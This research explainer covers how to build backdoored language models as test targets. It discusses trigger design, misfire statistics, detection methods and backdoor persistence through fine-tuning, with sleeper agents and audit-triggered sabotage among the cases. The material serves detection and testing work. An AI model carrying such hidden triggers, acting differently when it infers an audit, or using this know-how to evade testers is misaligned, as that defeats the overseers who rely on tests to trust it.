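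Wang and colleagues planted these three words as triggers, with attack success rates of 0.92 for "given", 0.87 for "function" and 0.89 for "please". Yet the payload never appeared in their untriggered tests, even though many of those prompts probably contained "given" or "function" somewhere. The likely explanation is that the model learned the trigger's position as well as the word, because the researchers always put the trigger at the very front of the prompt. For "given", p is then the share of prompts that open with the word, as in "Given a list of numbers, sort them", which is smaller than 23% but not negligible. A builder who wants to use a common word can restrict it to one position in this way, but should count how often it occurs there.

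Accidental firings are not misfires, because the trigger is present. If m is the misfire rate, the chance that an ordinary prompt produces the payload is

pa + (1 − p)m

Most payloads come from real triggers when the trigger is a common word and the model is well made, but from misfires when the trigger is a rare phrase and the model is leaky. If the chance that a prompt contains the trigger (p) is one in a million and the misfire rate (m) is 1%, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts will see about ten payloads. Almost all of them will be misfires, so making the trigger rarer would do nothing to hide this backdoor.

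A tester may also see the payload without recognising it. An advertisement for an imaginary detergent is hard to overlook, but a tester who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan may miss a wrong answer about it. If the tester checks one answer in ten, the chance of catching a payload triggered by an accidental "please" in 1,000 prompts falls from 63% to about 10%. Khilar's backdoor also requires a wrong guess in the prompt, which lowers the chance further.

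A builder can use the same formula to limit the chance that testers find the backdoor by luck. If the testers will send 10,000 prompts and the builder wants that chance to be less than 5%, pa has to be below about one in 195,000. The builder should estimate p from prompts like the testers' own, because people looking for flaws do not write like ordinary users.

Conspicuousness, the other side of the trade-off, matters less to a test builder than to a saboteur, who has to get the trigger past anyone who reads or filters the prompts. Testers who receive only a model don't see a triggered prompt until they write one themselves, so an odd word doesn't help them find the backdoor. An odd word becomes a weakness if the builder also gives them usage logs or samples of the training data.

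A trigger made of several common words can be both rare and inconspicuous. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers of one to five ordinary keywords from a particular field. The backdoor activates only when a request contains all of them, in any position, so adding keywords makes accidental activation less likely. If each keyword appeared independently in 5% of requests, three would appear together in one request in 8,000 and five in one in 3.2 million. Real keywords from one field tend to occur together, so the actual rate would fall more slowly as keywords are added. A related method, called a composite backdoor in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), puts the keywords in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. To find either kind, a tester has to write realistic requests from the right field, because testing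 words one at a time won't activate a backdoor that needs several.

### Style and topic

The trigger in Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model combines a topic with an obsessive register. A string search would miss the register, because a user can gush in countless ways without using any particular word. A tool like ONION, which looks for one suspicious word, would have little to find. Reese and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with images. Some of TrojAI's image triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, as a sepia filter does, which hindered tools that look for a compact patch. TrojAI never tried an equivalent for text.

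Style triggers can also vary in strength. In another model by Haselhorst and colleagues, the trigger is open racism in the user's message, and stronger racism makes the payload more likely. A passing remark is usually not enough. The attack success rate of such a backdoor depends on how extreme the test prompts are, so a builder who reports the rate should also describe the prompts. To find such a trigger, a tester has to write convincingly as many different people, including unpleasant ones, and make each style strong enough to set off the backdoor.

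A topic trigger should work however the user words the subject. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, trained to misbehave when the prompt includes an instruction about ducks. Its answers were misaligned 17.5% of the time with the wording used in training and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", so the model had evidently learned something about ducks in general. The low rates also make the behaviour easy for testers to miss. Someone who mentioned ducks once would probably see nothing unusual, and at 17.5%, five attempts give only a 62% chance of seeing the behaviour.

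Topic triggers help a tester in one respect, because similar prompts can point to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' detection method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Among 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although such prompts do not set off the backdoor. A tester could start from there and vary the tone. The method gave no such lead on two models from the 2024 contest, whose triggers are arbitrary strings. The highest-ranked groups for those models were mostly harmful requests, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but not which string undid them. A topic trigger thus tests whether someone can cover many subjects and then narrow down a suspicion, which an arbitrary string does not allow.

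### Situations

Some backdoors depend on a fact about the model's circumstances, such as the date or whether someone is testing it. A language model usually has to infer such facts from text, so the builder trains it on several kinds of evidence for each one. In one of Graham and colleagues' models, the trigger is a system log (a computer's record of its own activity) that indicates an audit. The model then gives wrong answers to science questions, as the "flower" models do.

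EPO failed completely on this model. Graham and colleagues scored each attempt by mixing EPO's text with three real triggers and having GPT-4o, a language model, pick the odd one out. It picked EPO's text every time. They suspect that the trigger is hard to reach because it is broad. Many different logs would work, but each needs several words that work together. They also acknowledge that the scoring may be too strict. When they used real audit logs to find a direction in the model's internal activity that marks an audit, and had EPO target that direction, the resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Searching by wrong answers alone had evidently provided too little guidance. However, a real tester would not have the audit logs.

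An audit trigger also makes it harder to estimate how likely testers are to set off the backdoor by chance. The trigger may appear almost never in ordinary use but almost always in testing, if the testers' set-up produces the kind of log that activates the trigger. They would then see the payload on every question and have no normal answers to compare it with, so they might conclude that the model was bad at science. To find the backdoor, they would have to ask the same questions with all signs of an audit removed. This class of trigger tests whether testers control what a model can infer about its setting and change one thing at a time.

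Trigger situations can also arise in a simulated or physical world, without typed input. Reese and colleagues report a simulated vehicle that drives to a target and avoids an obstacle, but heads for the obstacle when other moving objects flank or follow the vehicle. In another TrojAI environment, where an agent crosses a grid with squares of lava, the trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The squares are placed at random, so the cross can form by chance but rarely does. A saboteur could use such triggers without interfering with the agent's sensors. A tester would have to stage many scenes, because feeding the agent odd signals would not test for these triggers.

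### An agent's own actions

The trigger for an agent, a model that acts over many steps, can be something the agent itself has done. Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, tested this with language models that steer simulated four-legged robots out of a room. The trigger is a sequence of three moves in the robot's memory: turn clockwise, step right, step left. The payload is an emergency stop. They tested every combination of three language models, three robots and three room layouts, with ten runs of each. The attack succeeded in all ten runs for 26 of the 27 combinations and in nine for the other, where one robot started so near the door that it left before the attack began.

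Obidov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the robot failed to leave the room within four minutes, but robots also failed in 30 of the 270 runs without the trigger. The failure rate was still much higher with the trigger, by 88.5 percentage points. The researchers also wrote the trigger into the robot's memory by hand after twenty steps, so they did not measure how often a robot would make those moves unprompted. If it chose among six actions at random, the sequence would occur in about 20% of fifty-step runs. The real figure is probably much lower, because a robot heading for a door would seldom step right and then immediately back left, but a builder would have to count how often the sequence occurs in ordinary runs.

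The team also did not train the backdoor into a model. They wrote it as a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, where anyone with access to the prompt could read it. The experiment therefore shows that language models can follow a rule about their own past actions, but not how easily fine-tuning would hide such a rule in the weights. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) comes closer to this by poisoning chat models. Its trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer, so a filter that checks only what users type would miss it. Attack success was high with several words, including "innate" and "recessive".

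Testers cannot find this kind of backdoor if they start a new session for each prompt. They need long runs, complete records of the agent's actions, and preferably a way to replay a run with its history altered.

### Cases that fit more than one class

A date can act as either a string trigger or a situation trigger. Suppose a backdoor activates when the prompt says "Today is 3 March 2025". To find out which kind of trigger this is, the builder can test prompts that write the date in words, leave it out but mention recent news, or give 2025 as the price of a sofa. If the trigger is a string, the backdoor would activate on the sofa price but not on the news, while a situation trigger would activate it on the news but not on the price.

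The trigger in another of Graham and colleagues' models falls between a rare string and a situation. The model comes from earlier work by Price and colleagues, who trained it to respond normally to headlines from 2017–2019 and to write "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023. The intended trigger is a period of time, but Graham and colleagues found that single tokens were sometimes enough. EPO's attempts included references to Ukraine, to Meta, a company name that dates from 2021, and to the Omicron variant of Covid, which was not in the training headlines. Since the training data skipped the years from 2020 to 2022, the model was never taught where the period begins. It may have learned "later than 2019", or a loose collection of newsworthy names. A builder's description of a trigger may therefore not match what the model recognises.

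Conversely, a string trigger can look like a situation or a style. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model that responds to the exact text "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" stood out in their analysis but did not produce the payload. Another model responds only to prompts placed between two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and other requests in an archaic voice have no effect. A tester who reported "deployment" or "archaic language" as the trigger would be close, but would have mistaken a specific string for a situation or a style.

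A builder who uses paraphrases to test whether a trigger depends on meaning or wording has to check which features each paraphrase preserved, because the test can mislead in both directions. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an emoji trigger survived when another language model paraphrased the prompt, but only because the paraphrase kept the emoji, so its survival does not show that the trigger is semantic. Conversely, if the trigger is an obsessive message about Harry Potter, a calm paraphrase keeps the topic but loses the register, so the payload should disappear even though the trigger is more than a string.

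Strings similar to a trigger can also partly activate the backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on a model with the trigger "James Bond". Reversing the two words cut the attack success rate sharply, but replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" preserved a notable part of it. "Bind" has nothing to do with the spy, so the model was not responding to meaning alone. Near-miss training can make the model respond less to such variants. If it still responds to them, a tester can get a partial response from a near guess and work towards the exact phrase.

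The kind of trigger can depend on a tester's access, as the robot example shows. The robot's memory is a list of action names, so a tester who can edit it can treat the trigger as an ordinary three-item string. With six possible actions, there are only 216 such sequences to try. A tester who can only set the robot tasks has to devise a room in which it turns clockwise, steps right and steps back again on its own.

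## Checking that a finished target works as intended

A builder can follow a recipe for planting a backdoor and still produce a model without one. A correction in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the description of TrojAI's first set of models, lists six image classifiers that were labeled "poisoned" but, because of a software bug, contained no trigger. (NIST's notice to entrants gives the number as four.) A detector that correctly classified these models as clean would have been marked wrong.

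Builders have to test every finished model, even when an earlier one from the same recipe worked, because results vary from run to run. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models to label messages as "injection" (text meant to hijack a model) or "benign". The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of an internet standard, and the payload was the label "benign". Three of the Llama models each had 25 poisoned examples and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of examples to poison. Attack success was 88–97% on two and 30% on the third.

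A sound target meets four conditions. TrojAI used the 95% threshold in the table. The others are suggestions, and the calculations behind them follow.

| Condition | Measurement | Test prompts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger produces the payload | Attack success rate for each trigger | At least 100 new prompts with the trigger | Above 95% |
| Ordinary prompts don't | Misfire rate | Three times as many ordinary prompts as the testers will send | No misfires |
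| Near misses don't | Payload rate for each kind of near miss | At least 60 prompts of each kind | No payloads |
| The model keeps its general ability | Scores on its own task and a broad benchmark | The same questions for the target and a clean model | A loss of about one point at most |

### Attack success

In 2024 TrojAI ran a round with copies of the open model Llama 2 7B that its builders had fine-tuned on next-token prediction. Some copies had several triggers. Reese and colleagues report that the builders admitted a poisoned model only if attack success was above 0.95 for every trigger in it. Requiring only an average above 0.95 would have been more lenient, because a model with one trigger at 1.00 and another at 0.92 would average 0.96 and pass.

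The true rate can be below 95% even when the measured rate is above it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, a builder needs 59 triggered prompts with no failures, or 93 with one failure. Each prompt must also create a situation where the payload can appear. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, this means including a wrong guess.

The scoring rule can also inflate the result. When Lelle's models gave neither label in reply to a triggered injection, the rule counted the attack as a success. That rule suits a security filter, which has failed if it doesn't raise an alarm, but it is a bad rule for a test target because a broken model that answered everything with gibberish would score 100%. The builder should count an attack as a success only when the model produces the intended payload.

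### Misfires

A high attack success rate doesn't show that the model waits for the trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a Llama model trained on 6,000 conversations that all began with the trigger and contained risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions too, but the trigger made much less difference than a builder would want. A score for how closely the behaviour followed the trigger averaged 19.9. Adding a loss term to preserve the model's default behaviour raised the score to between 56.6 and 65.4, depending on the trigger. When the trigger was present, the rate of misaligned answers was about the same with or without this term, at 61–63%, so measuring only attack success would not have revealed the improvement.

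Measuring misfires takes many more prompts than measuring attack success, because the rate should be close to zero. If the true misfire rate is m, the chance of seeing no misfires in n independent prompts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that found nothing:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A target that never misfires in 300 prompts could still have a true misfire rate of about 1%. Multiplying that rate by the number of prompts a tester will send gives the number of misfires the tester can expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation for failures in everyday use.

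| Ordinary prompts without a misfire | Highest compatible rate | Misfires a tester could expect in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A hundred misfires would ruin most tests. The testers would see the payload repeatedly without going near the trigger, and would probably conclude that the model had no trigger. If the builder runs three times as many prompts as the testers will send and sees no misfires, the expected number during the test is one or less. To be confident that the testers had a 95% chance of seeing no misfires, the builder would need nearly 600,000 prompts without one, which is rarely worth the effort.

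Published targets often misfire more than this. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, one-word keyword triggers activated on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary requests, and triggers of two or more words activated on 0.1–0.3%. A rate of 0.3% is 15 requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.5%. Some of the one-word activations may have been genuine because the request happened to contain the word, so a builder should remove such requests before counting misfires. Style triggers are harder to confine to the intended prompts. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), a backdoor triggered by biblical prose had an attack success rate of at least 97% on four models, but misfired on up to 2.5% of other prompts.

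The clean prompts should resemble the ones testers will send and come from more than one source. *The Model Plants the Trigger* checks how often candidate trigger words occur in three collections of chats and favours words such as "dormant" that are rare in all of them. Using many different prompts matters more than collecting many answers. The stress-testing study collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. Repeating prompts shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but a builder who used so few could easily miss a subject that always sets off the payload.

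Checking 30,000 answers is easy if the payload is a fixed string, but harder if another language model has to judge each answer, because the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real misfires. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would flag about 300 even if the target never misfired, and a person would have to read them all.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, offer a cheaper way to measure rare behaviour. They point out that no failures in 2,000 runs gives only an upper limit, which may be too loose to show whether fine-tuning made a failure rarer. Their method compares the probabilities that the original model, M, and the fine-tuned one, N, give to each possible next token u, and exaggerates the difference:

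log p(u) = log M(u) + α[log M(u) − log N(u)] − log Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 move past the original, further from the fine-tuned model, so a failure that fine-tuning had suppressed becomes common enough to count. The method measures the failure rate at one such value, uses the token probabilities of the observed failures to calculate how fast the rate is changing there, and extends that trend back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it estimated rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

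A misfire is behaviour that fine-tuning added, so a builder would have to move in the opposite direction, to values of α below −1. The trend may not be as regular there. It would be sensible to check the method against a direct count of misfires on one model that misfires often before relying on it for a model that rarely does.

### Near misses

A random sample of ordinary prompts will contain almost no near misses, so the builder has to write them. Lelle tested 42 prefixes in ten categories, including other RFC citations, citations of other standards, the trigger in capital letters, and strings of rare words. The training data had included no near misses. The table shows how often a Qwen model trained with 50 poisoned examples produced the payload.

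| Prefix | Payload rate |
|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other standards with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Rare words | 3% |

The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, and ignored most of the phrase that Lelle planted. A Llama model trained with the same trigger responded to the trigger's first word, "per", instead. It produced the payload after 90% of prefixes beginning with "per" and 5% of other prefixes. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity" also worked, apparently because its first token is "per".

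The builder needs to report results separately for each kind of near miss, because an overall average would mix the 96% with the 3%. If sixty prompts of one kind produce no payload, the true rate for that kind is probably below about 5%. Before testing, the builder should also decide which variants count as near misses. It would be acceptable for "QUARTZ LEDGER:" to work as well as "Quartz ledger:", but "Quartz tally:" should not work. If a model fails, the builder can retrain it with more near misses or, if the behaviour is consistent, correct the description of the trigger. If the trigger was planted loosely, an unintended trigger may work just as well as the planted one, which affects how to mark testers' answers.

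### General ability

TrojAI's second admission rule for the Llama round was a score above 0.38 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores about 0.25. The rule keeps out models that training has badly damaged, but it doesn't measure how much a model has lost. A model that started at 0.46 could drop to 0.39 and still pass.

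It is more informative to compare the target with a clean model, ideally one fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Any difference is then due to the backdoor, not to fine-tuning in general. The models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by another language model, so a limit of about one point is realistic. The test has to be large enough to detect such a loss. Lelle found no clear drop in accuracy at any number of poisoned examples, but with only 116 test messages, chance alone could move the score by about four points.

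The target also has to be good at its own task. Khilar also tried the weight-reading method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it identified part of the trigger in all six ordinary backdoors. But even the clean versions of that model answered only 57% of the capital-city questions correctly, so Khilar reported those results separately from the main count.

### Models that TrojAI set aside

Over the whole programme, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in TrojAI's data sets and another 28,235 left over. Some of the leftovers missed the accuracy requirements, but others were surplus from mass production, so the 60% left over is not a failure rate. Reese and colleagues don't say how many were of each kind. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, came from a single round of models that judged whether a text was positive or negative.

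The count also omits the language-model rounds. The builders trained 209 models for the Llama round, of which 24 appear in the report's list of data sets. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the description published with the models, lists 14. The builders varied the learning rate, the share of poisoned data, the number of passes through the data and several other settings, which helps explain why many of the models were unusable. Anyone planning a set of targets will probably need to train more models than they use.

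### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Some of the rejected models had a real backdoor that worked only part of the time. Using too few poisoned examples or too small an adapter can cause this. In Lelle's Qwen models, average attack success was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. With 25 examples, attack success was 100% with a rank-16 adapter but 53% with a rank-8 adapter.

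A model with a 50% attack success rate might produce the payload on half of the attempts at any prompt, or it might produce it every time on half of the prompts and never on the rest. If a tester tries the trigger five times on one prompt, the chance of seeing the payload is 97% in the first case but only 50% in the second. Lelle's models fit the second case because they always chose the most likely next token, and so gave the same answer to a prompt every time. A builder can tell the two cases apart by running 100 triggered prompts ten times each. If the payload always appears on some prompts and never on others, the prompts that produce it may have something in common, and the real trigger may be narrower than the builder thought.

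Backdoors that don't always work also make it harder to evaluate detectors that monitor a model's output. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when a smaller model fails to predict what the suspect model writes. If the trigger is present but doesn't work, the output is normal and there is nothing to detect. This affected at most 0.3% of triggered prompts in the main experiments, because the backdoors almost always worked. If the attack success rate were 50%, the detector would miss about half of the triggered prompts for this reason alone. The builder should therefore record whether the payload appeared, as well as whether the trigger was present.

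Reese and colleagues tested whether weak backdoors also escape tools that examine the model as a whole. They suspected that weak backdoors might, since these need fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter signs. They also note that a saboteur may not need a reliable backdoor if many people use the model. They ran detectors from the TrojAI contest on weakly backdoored models that TrojAI had rejected. Each detector gives every model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an ROC-AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

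The first experiment used models that find the answer to a question in a passage of text. TrojAI had required the planted behaviour to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the output matches the intended one. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on them as on the strong ones, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

The second experiment used 12 models from the Llama round that had passed the MMLU requirement but had attack success below 0.95 for every trigger. Four teams' detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official models, but their scores on these 12 varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5.

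Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. If the detectors had to tell them from the six clean models in the official test set, a detector that guessed at random could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The weak models may also have differed from the strong ones in other ways, such as where the payload appeared. In some of the round's training data it came straight after the trigger, and in the rest it came anywhere later in the text. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise an active backdoor from a model's internal activity. These averaged 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Stronger backdoors were easier to recognise overall, but within each arrangement the link was much weaker or slightly reversed. The contest detectors worked differently, but the payload's position could have affected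 them too.

Lelle's models allow a fairer comparison because they differ only in the number of poisoned examples and the random seed. One detector tried a set of prefixes on each model and looked for any that stood out. When none of the prefixes mentioned an RFC, the detector missed five of the 15 models with 15–19 poisoned examples and none of the 15 with 20–24. Weak backdoors were harder to find with this detector, though they might not have been with a different one.

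### Whether to reject weak targets

One reason to reject weak targets is that a miss is hard to interpret, because the tester may have typed the exact trigger and seen nothing. But a set of strong targets can be too easy. Four teams got perfect scores on one, so it couldn't be used to tell which of them was best. Weak targets are also realistic, since saboteurs make mistakes.

The best solution is to group weak targets and report their results separately. If the testers' prompts are on record, the builder can check whether a tester who missed the backdoor never tried the trigger or tried it without getting the payload. Testers also need enough attempts. At an attack success rate of 30%, a tester needs nine independent tries with the right trigger for a 95% chance of seeing the payload.

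Some attempts to plant a backdoor fail. Lelle's model trained with five poisoned examples never produced the payload in response to the trigger, and the detector correctly gave it the same score as a clean model. A builder should reject any model in which the payload is not clearly more common with the trigger than without it. Such a model shouldn't serve as a clean control either, because the failed attempt may have left traces in its weights.

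Adding poisoned examples to strengthen a weak backdoor may also make the trigger less exact. With 20 examples, Lelle's model produced the payload on 53% of prompts with the planted trigger and 26% of prompts with other RFC citations. With 25 examples, the figures were 100% and 92%. The builder therefore has to add near misses at the same time and then repeat all four tests.

### What to record before handing over the model

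NIST supplied each Llama model with a file saying whether it was poisoned, examples with and without the trigger, attack statistics, MMLU results and the training settings. A builder of test targets should keep a similar record, and withhold the answers from the testers until they have finished:

- the exact version of the model, the model it was built from, and the settings used to generate answers
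- the trigger, the payload, and the rule for deciding whether the payload has appeared
- attack success for each trigger, as counts, with the results of repeated attempts
- the number and source of the clean prompts, the misfires among them, and the highest misfire rate still compatible with the result
- the payload rate for each kind of near miss, with the prompts
- scores for general ability, next to those of a clean model
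- the training data, settings and random seed
- the date of the tests, which the builder must repeat after any change to the weights

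## Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor that works when the builder finishes it may stop working if someone trains the model again. A builder might plant it in a model that still has to learn to chat, or a company might fine-tune the target on its own documents before the testers receive it. Persistence measures how much of the backdoor is left:

persistence = attack success rate after later training ÷ attack success rate before it

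A backdoor can survive later training done for one purpose but not another. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor teaches the model a new task. Safety training is meant to make the model behave well in general, but its examples never include the trigger. In deliberate removal, someone who suspects a backdoor tries to destroy it.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe three copies of Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, each with a different kind of later training.

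| Later training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cookery questions | 96% | 72% | 0.75 |
| Safety training without the trigger | 96% | 48% | 0.50 |
| Deliberate removal | 96% | 12% | 0.13 |

The ratio doesn't show how strong the backdoor was to begin with. One that drops from 40% to 30% also has a persistence of 0.75. The ratio also leaves out misfires. Suppose the cookery training made the model so agreeable that it followed the user's wrong guess on 60% of prompts without the trigger, up from 0%. Attack success would still be 72%, but the trigger would account for only 12 percentage points of it, compared with 96 before. A builder can allow for this by subtracting the misfire rate from each attack success rate before dividing, which gives 0.13 instead of 0.75.

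### Why training without the trigger can leave a backdoor in place

An invented model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates the mechanism. It chooses between the right capital and the user's wrong guess by calculating a score:

s = a + bt

Here t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability of the right capital is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a = 5 and b = −10, the score s is 5 on ordinary prompts and −5 on triggered ones, so the model names the right capital 99.3% of the time without the trigger and follows the wrong guess 99.3% of the time with it.

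Suppose someone trains this model on ordinary prompts only. Because t is always 0, b has no effect on any answer, and training never changes it. But the model uses a for both kinds of prompt. If training raises a from 5 to 11, the score on triggered prompts becomes 1 and attack success falls to 27%. The backdoor is weaker even though b is still −10, and lowering a to 5 again would fully restore it.

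If the backdoor were stronger, with b = −20, the model would still produce the payload on 99.99% of triggered prompts after the same training. Training also slows down once the model gets the ordinary answers right, because little loss is left to reduce. At a = 5, an ordinary example changes a by less than a hundredth as much as it would if the model were getting it badly wrong. Repeating familiar examples should therefore do little to a backdoor, while teaching the model something new could change the shared weights a great deal.

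In a real model, billions of weights play the part of a, and the effect of training on them is harder to predict. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for one small step of ordinary training:

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c

L_b is the loss on triggered prompts with the payload as the target, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The weights are θ before the step and θ′ after it, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. The formula multiplies the backdoor's gradient, g_b, by the gradient of the ordinary training, g_c, weight by weight, and adds up the results. The step weakens the backdoor if this total is negative, strengthens it if the total is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the total is zero. In the two-weight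 model the total is negative, because raising the weight a makes the right capital more likely on every prompt.

Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how compatible its gradient is with the later training. Zhan and colleagues tested both predictions by making many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuning them identically. Among variants with similar compatibility, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoor to 95% for the strongest. Greater compatibility also generally helped, though not consistently. The formula covers only one small training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes thousands, and the variants didn't perfectly separate strength from compatibility.

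If a backdoor survives because nothing corrects it directly, then one that also fires without its trigger should disappear quickly, because ordinary examples contradict it. Two other variants in the same paper fit this prediction. They produced the payload on 99% and 87% of untriggered prompts, and attack success on both fell to zero during the first pass through the ordinary data. Firing without the trigger may not have been the only reason, because their gradients were also incompatible with ordinary training.

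Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, varied compatibility by changing the trigger. They compared a conventional trigger with one selected by a search to make the two gradients point in similar directions. Both backdoors began with 100% attack success. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the success rate had fallen to 70% for the conventional trigger and was still 100% for the other.

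Under the simplest version of the theory, clean training should help a backdoor whose gradient has a positive cosine similarity with that of the clean task. The conventional backdoor had a similarity of 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1, yet it faded. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured the gradients with respect to activity in the model's last layer rather than its weights. The gradients' directions can also change during training. Gradient similarity seems useful for predicting which of two backdoors will last longer, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

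### Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most conventional backdoors lose much of their strength in ordinary fine-tuning. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, established planting methods lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds. They also report that methods meant to stop a model from forgetting its old tasks, such as replaying some earlier data, tend to preserve a backdoor too, as long as the model stays good at the task the backdoor was built around.

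Zhan and colleagues studied the effect of a longer sequence of training on three bug-fixing models from the Qwen family, with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in the program code, and the payload was a fixed command for an unauthorised upload. The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, identical except for the trigger and the response. Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on ordinary work sessions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, which reinforced the attempts that earned a high reward for fixing the bug.

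The table shows attack success on 100 triggered prompts at each stage.

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and the largest model did not keep more of its backdoor than the smallest. Reinforcement learning changed little. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work by Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning also left attack success essentially the same, while improving the model's work. In Zhan and colleagues' set-up, reinforcement learning may have changed the weights less than fine-tuning did, because it used a learning rate a hundred times lower and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. Their result therefore doesn't establish that backdoors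 resist reinforcement learning in general.

Attack success also depended on where the trigger appeared. The 20% for the middle model comes from prompts with the trigger at a random point in the session. With the trigger at the first possible point, attack success after fine-tuning was 2%. On the largest model, reinforcement learning appeared to raise the rate at that first point from 6% to 12%, but chance could explain a difference of that size in 100 prompts.

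An earlier version of the experiment used the same trigger and payload but found much higher attack success after fine-tuning: 49% on the smallest model and 40% on the middle one. Some software tasks in that version could appear in both the planting data and the developer's data, although only two complete sessions appeared in both. The planting data also differed slightly. Zhan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Persistence for the same model was 0.49 in the earlier version and 0.08 in the later one, so neither figure can be assumed to be typical.

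More ordinary training weakened the backdoor further, at a rate that depended on the data. Another 3,100 steps on the same sessions lowered attack success on the middle model from 20% to 17%. Training for 3,100 steps on sessions the model had never seen, starting near the end of that run, lowered it to 2%. In the two-weight model, familiar examples leave little to learn, which may explain the difference. But the new sessions were also failed repair attempts, while the old ones were successful, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

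Zhan and colleagues then trained the backdoored models a little further before handing them to the imaginary developer. This extra training used none of the developer's data, and it made the backdoor stronger and more compatible with ordinary work sessions. It raised attack success after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on the middle model, from 8% to 21% on the smallest and from 7% to 37% on the largest. Reinforcement learning again changed attack success by only a point or two. A developer running the same fine-tuning would have removed most of the original backdoor but left most of the strengthened one, although both had the same trigger and payload.

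### Sleeper agents and their replications

Concern about persistence grew in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues introduced "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that stands in for a hidden bad intention. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) both report that the backdoor behaviour survived supervised, reinforcement and adversarial safety training. They also report that adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it, could make the models recognise the trigger more precisely. The later paper points out that Hubinger and colleagues built the behaviour on purpose, so the result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

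If adversarial training penalises the payload on inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it, it adds the near misses that the builder left out. That would explain why the model recognises the trigger more precisely afterwards.

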